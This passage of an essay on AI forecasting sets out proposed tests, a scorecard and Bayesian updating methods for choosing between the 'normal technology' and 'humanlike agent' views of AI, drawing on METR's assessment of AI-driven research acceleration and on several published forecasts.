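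The proofs are also relevant to whether AI performance has a ceiling. If raw computation turns out to be as effective in mathematics as it is in chess, there may be more such fields than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. The proofs provide almost no evidence about how fast AI will spread through the economy, since a theorem can be proved without anyone having to adopt it.

AI 2027 made the same mistaken prediction about science. The mistake is less damaging to its view, because progress was faster than predicted and its view expects faster progress sooner or later. But it doesn't deserve credit for foreseeing the proof, which almost nobody did. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s.

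The normal-technology view therefore loses more credibility, though nobody can say exactly how much, because neither side recorded a probability beforehand. If the events of the autumn were twice as likely under the humanlike-agent view, a reader who was 50% confident in the normal-technology view would now be 33% confident in it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument doesn't depend on what AI can prove, so the confidence of a reader who cares mainly about jobs and growth should fall by less.

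### Two linked forecasts

A better test would separate the two things that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt: that AI will soon be able to do open-ended AI research, and that this would lead to superintelligence. The first forecast extends the shadow evaluations:

*By the end of 2030, will AI agents working alone do at least as well as human researchers in a blind test of open-ended AI research?*

Organisers from outside the AI companies should run the test on at least 30 unpublished papers by people. For each paper, agents would get the original question, three months, and as much computing power as the human team used. An editor would put both papers into the same style, and three experts who had worked on neither would choose the better one. The answer is "yes" if the experts choose the agents' papers at least half the time. If the agents' true chance of winning each comparison were only 30%,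 they would pass by luck about 2% of the time. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void.

The second forecast counts only if the answer to the first is "yes":

*By the end of 2034, will a team of AI systems have beaten a team of professional forecasters by at least five Metaculus points per question in two consecutive years, under the rules proposed earlier for geopolitical questions?*

Forecasting is a good test because no laboratory can speed up world events. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people already forecast about as well as is possible. If they are right, even an AI system that had redesigned itself many times should not forecast much better than people. The probabilities below are illustrations.

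| Forecast | Answer | Probability, normal-technology view | Probability, humanlike-agent view | Confidence in normal-technology view, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches people at open-ended AI research | Yes | 0.20 | 0.65 | 24% |
| AI matches people at open-ended AI research | No | 0.80 | 0.35 | 70% |
| It then pulls ahead at forecasting | Yes | 0.10 | 0.60 | 14% |
| It then pulls ahead at forecasting | No | 0.90 | 0.40 | 69% |

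An undecided reader would learn something from these forecasts whichever way they came out, which is not true of most of the earlier ones. If AI passed both tests, a reader who began 50% confident in the normal-technology view would end at about 5%. If it passed the first and failed the second, the reader's confidence would fall to 24% after the first test and recover to 41% after the second, because Narayanan expects self-improvement without superintelligence.

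## How to combine the results and revise a judgement

The forecasts about jobs, working hours, contests and research each test a different part of the disagreement, and their results will come in over about ten years. Combining them requires a list that stays fixed once the first results are in, and care not to count the same evidence twice.

### A scorecard for 2028, 2030 and 2035

The table below has at least one forecast for each kind of evidence. The probabilities are made up to illustrate the method. Neither group has endorsed them, and readers should substitute their own.

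| Evidence | Forecast | Source | Normal-technology view | Humanlike-agent view | Informative from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | By the end of 2028, an outside assessor finds that a leading company's models are improving at least four times as fast as before AI helped, mostly because of AI | METR, or another assessor with access to the company | 10% | 50% | Late 2027 |
| Forecasting | A team of AI systems beats a team of professionals by five Metaculus points per question in both 2027 and 2028 | Metaculus | 10% | 40% | Early 2028 |
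| Persuasion | By the end of 2028, AI talks at least 1.5 times as many people as trained salespeople do into giving up money | A preregistered trial with about 700 people in each group | 15% | 45% | The first trial |
| Open-ended AI research | By the end of 2030, agents do at least as well as human researchers in a blind test | Organisers from outside the AI companies | 20% | 65% | 2027 |
| Discovery | By the end of 2030, *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year include an experimental result for which AI chose the hypothesis and planned the experiments | *Science* and the published paper | 15% | 50% | 2028 |
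| Delegation | By the end of 2030, three large US malpractice insurers cover an unsupervised general-purpose agent for no more than they charge a doctor for the same work | Insurers' filings with state regulators | 5% | 30% | 2029 |
| Adoption | AI helps with over 30% of US working hours in 2030 | Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey | 3% | 25% | 2028 |
| Software jobs | The US has at least 25% fewer software developers and programmers in 2030 than in 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 4% | 30% | 2028 |
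| Reabsorption | Under 55% of displaced workers have jobs in January 2030 although GDP is growing | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2% | 12% | August 2028 |
| Output | US output per hour is at least 25% higher in 2035 than in 2030 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 3% | 45% | 2032 |

The discovery forecast leaves out mathematics because AI has already made major discoveries there. The earlier version of the output forecast ended in 2032. The current one covers a later period, so its probability on the humanlike-agent view is higher. If nobody runs the persuasion trial or the blind research test, the row for that test shouldn't count for either side.

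The answer in most rows will probably be "no", whichever view is right. This is hard to avoid because the two views differ most about dramatic events, and even people who expect those events are unsure when they will happen.

### When several results have one cause

Suppose three indicators each favour the humanlike-agent view by 3 to 1, and a reader starts at even odds. If the indicators are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios to get odds of 27 to 1, which raises confidence in the humanlike-agent view from 50% to about 96%. If all three reflect a single cause, the second and third add nothing to the first, so the odds rise only to 3 to 1 and confidence to 75%.

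Results are independent if, once we knew which view was true, learning one result would not help us predict the others. Real indicators are usually only partly independent. To account for this, we can take the results in order and ask how likely each new result was under each view, *given the results already in*.

| Result | Probability, humanlike-agent view | Probability, normal-technology view | Likelihood ratio in favour of humanlike-agent view | Confidence in humanlike-agent view, from 50% |
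|---|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Second, given the first | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 83% |
| Third, given the first two | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 85% |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Models that reason at length before answering drove the acceleration in all three, so together the three measures should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

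Grading a forecast raises the same problem. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. AI Futures Project averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate. I think most people would agree with that choice, but it lowered the estimate by about ten percentage points.

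They were less careful in August. By then they had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive: extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident. But all three methods fed into the same model, and the same people had guessed the inputs. They concede in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

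Dependence between the rows matters just as much when every answer is "no". Multiplying the ratios for all ten rows of the scorecard would then give odds of 77 to 1 and put an undecided reader at 99% on the normal-technology view. That is far too confident, because all ten answers could be "no" simply because strong AGI is coming later than its supporters expected. A better method is to estimate the chance of getting all ten "no" answers together. If that chance is 50% on the normal-technology view and 20% on the humanlike-agent view, the reader should end at 71% on the normal-technology view.

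### Early and late indicators

Cotra, who came third among 421 people in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, expects AI to beat the best experts at any remote computer work by the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* argues that if she might be right, indicators that give some warning would be ideal. National statistics such as output per hour will come too late to provide that warning.

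Early indicators have the opposite weakness, since several steps separate them from any effect on society. The most important so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

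If this is right, it is a big change from the summer, when research speed-up was one of the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*. It also fits poorly with the joint essay in Asterisk, in which both groups expected AI research to accelerate before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so".

But the estimate is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A doubling on well-defined tasks also may not carry over to messier work.

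Anthropic set a threshold for this kind of result before METR reported. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy, in force since July, defines "dramatically accelerated progress" by two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic says it may be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

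Writing the threshold down first was good practice. But METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so people who agree on the threshold can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. A scorecard should specify which estimate counts, and the simplest choice is the assessor's central one.

### Why "nothing has happened yet" is weak evidence

How much we learn from a quiet period depends on when each forecaster expected it to end. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, lists the dates by which each of its three forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The last column assumes that the normal-technology view gives a 95% chance of no Automated Coder by April 2030.

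| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Confidence in normal-technology view if there is none by April 2030, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 90% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 70% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 66% |

None of them gave more than about a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2027, so its absence in December 2026 should move an undecided reader from 50% to only about 52%. Someone who points out in late 2026 that they still have a job has offered almost no evidence.

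If the same evidence is still missing in 2030, that would nearly refute Kokotajlo's version of the humanlike-agent view but would weaken Lifland's much less. Lifland's wide range of dates honestly reflects uncertainty, but it means that a reader should test particular forecasts rather than the humanlike-agent view in general. Otherwise, the view's supporters can always fall back on the latest date that any of them has given.

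### Recording surprises

A surprising result is useful only if someone wrote down beforehand how unlikely it was. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) could check how unlikely METR's result had been because they had already published their model. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up overall progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%.

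They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario expected AI to make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, then for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast.

An observation this surprising could mean that the world has changed, that the model was wrong, or that the measurement was. Lifland and colleagues looked hard at how their model might have gone wrong. But one of their main methods kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which more or less takes the measurement as correct. Suppose an assessment like METR's would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI had really caused so large a speed-up, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who had given the speed-up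 a 4% chance should then raise it to 20%:

**(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 0.20**

That is a fivefold increase, but the speed-up still probably isn't that large. Other evidence of acceleration, such as record benchmark scores, would raise the figure further, but it overlaps with METR's evidence because METR also used benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not record a probability for this result, so nobody can say exactly how much it should count against their view. If they would have given it 1%, a confirmed speed-up would favour the humanlike-agent view by up to 4 to 1. If they would have given it 3%, a confirmed speed-up would hardly favour either view. A result that neither side expected can still favour one of them, and we need both sides' probabilities to know whether it does.

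Some surprises won't be on anybody's list, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wasn't. When one happens, the best a reader can do is write down that day the probability they think they would have given it a month earlier, and treat that number with suspicion. They can then add a row for similar future events, but shouldn't score that row on the event that prompted it.

### Keeping thresholds still

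People who move a threshold rarely feel that they are cheating. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* again in August, it found progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, up from 65%. But it had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss, since the scenario had expected a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified and the best real score was 74.5%. Leaving out old questions can be reasonable when measuring the current pace, but the rise partly reflects the change in questions. The forecasters also wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of AI's prominence in public debate, on which they had made their largest error. Perhaps they should have, but a better measure should be added before the next result is known, and the old one should still be scored alongside it.

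The people who publish a measure sometimes change it. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that AI can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks behind it from 170 to 228, which changed METR's estimates for many models. The AI Futures Project listed the switch to the new version among its reasons for shortening its forecasts in April. A forecast based on this measure therefore has to name the version. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so forecasts of persuasion's risk rating could no longer be settled.

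*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is a good safeguard against these problems. Anyone can do the same with the scorecard above by writing one sentence next to each row, before its closing date, saying what evidence would reverse the verdict.

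### Who is keeping track

The joint essay of November 2025 ended by announcing that the two groups behind it were working together on metrics to tell their two futures apart. Over a year later, no such metrics seem to have appeared. A list that both sides agreed on would be more useful than any list by outsiders, including the one above.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system. AI as Normal Technology describes the goal as "situational awareness of the present", which is more modest than forecasting. The two sides disagree even about things that anyone can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that effort spent on prediction will be wasted until measurement improves. Better measurement would certainly help, but forecasting seems useful already, because people who have to write down a forecast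 soon find out which measurements they lack.

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the project that had an agent publish an iPhone app, is already trying to provide early warnings. Its 17 members, whom Kapoor and colleagues recruited from academia, government, civil society and industry, have a range of expectations about AI. A mixed team matters most when a result is ambiguous, because members who disagree about the future are less likely to agree on a convenient interpretation.

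The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The same computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters answer questions about AI over several years, so it's possible to see who changed their minds and when. If a survey recruits new people each time, its results may shift because the respondents are different, even if nobody has changed their mind.

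### Which predictions to trust

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the most famous success in this field. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That is true of its predictions about the technology, but Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about social effects mostly got even the direction of change wrong.

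Cotra's record alone could be luck, but a larger group showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on the 421 people who made forecasts around the start of 2025 in the contest Cotra did so well in. Many were fairly junior AI professionals, and half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
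|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

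The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. So enthusiasts predict AI's effects on society badly, sometimes exaggerating them and sometimes underestimating them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that few people foresaw how many users would become attached to AI companions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened.

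The remedy is to use less extreme probabilities for the scorecard's social and economic rows than for its technical ones. For example, the table gives the forecast about software jobs a probability of 4% on the normal-technology view and 30% on the other. A reader who doubts that anyone can predict employment this well might write 8% and 25%. A "yes" would then lower that reader's confidence in the normal-technology view from 50% to 24%, rather than to 12%.

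Most technical forecasts have been too cautious lately. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. But the comparison covers only AI's capabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor never said would improve slowly, and it gives no reason to trust the same leaders' forecasts about jobs.

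A good short-term forecasting record doesn't show whose long-term view is right either. In the 2025 contest, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree about when AGI will arrive largely because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. Forecasting the scores correctly can't settle what they mean.

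### Scoring the forecasters

The State of AI Report publishes the results of its own annual predictions. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is a score of 48%, or 57% counting partly right predictions as half. Few commentators are this open about their mistakes. But without probabilities we can't tell whether 48% is good, because that depends on how likely the predictions were to come true.

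Recording probabilities and using the Brier score solves this problem. Suppose that by 2036 only three of the scorecard's ten rows have come out "yes": the fourfold pace of AI research, persuasion, and open-ended AI research. The normal-technology column would score 0.22 and the humanlike-agent column 0.15 (lower is better). The humanlike-agent column would do better despite the seven "no" answers because the normal-technology column had given low probabilities to the three "yes" events.

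That would still be a narrow basis for calling one side the better forecasters. Two of the three "yes" rows are about AI research and could easily have the same cause, so the winning side might have been right about only one thing.

### When forecasters change their minds

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

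Counting Patel's announcement as evidence in addition to the autumn's proofs would count the proofs twice. Two weeks after the announcement, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil could see the same proofs, so the gap between their forecasts shows how differently well-informed people can read the same evidence. Averaging their dates would not add to that evidence.

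The reaction to METR's assessment is an even clearer example. Within a week, Lorica, Cotra, and Lifland and colleagues all published pieces treating it as important. All three were responding to the same document, so they weren't independent evidence, though they might seem so to someone who read them all. Lifland and colleagues also list half a dozen ways of estimating when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers, most of which point to 2027. Several of these rely on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's study of Anthropic, so if Anthropic is unusual or its figures are too optimistic, several estimates would be wrong for the same reason.

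An opinion counts as extra evidence when the person holding it has seen something that others can't. METR's staff read material that Anthropic redacted, so their conclusion is stronger evidence than the published part of their argument. When a forecaster with a good record reads the public evidence very differently from you, that is a reason to recheck your own probabilities, in case you have missed something.

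Forecasts that move back and forth, as Kokotajlo's have, are not necessarily a bad sign, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows its development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so readers can start scoring these forecasts in little more than a year.
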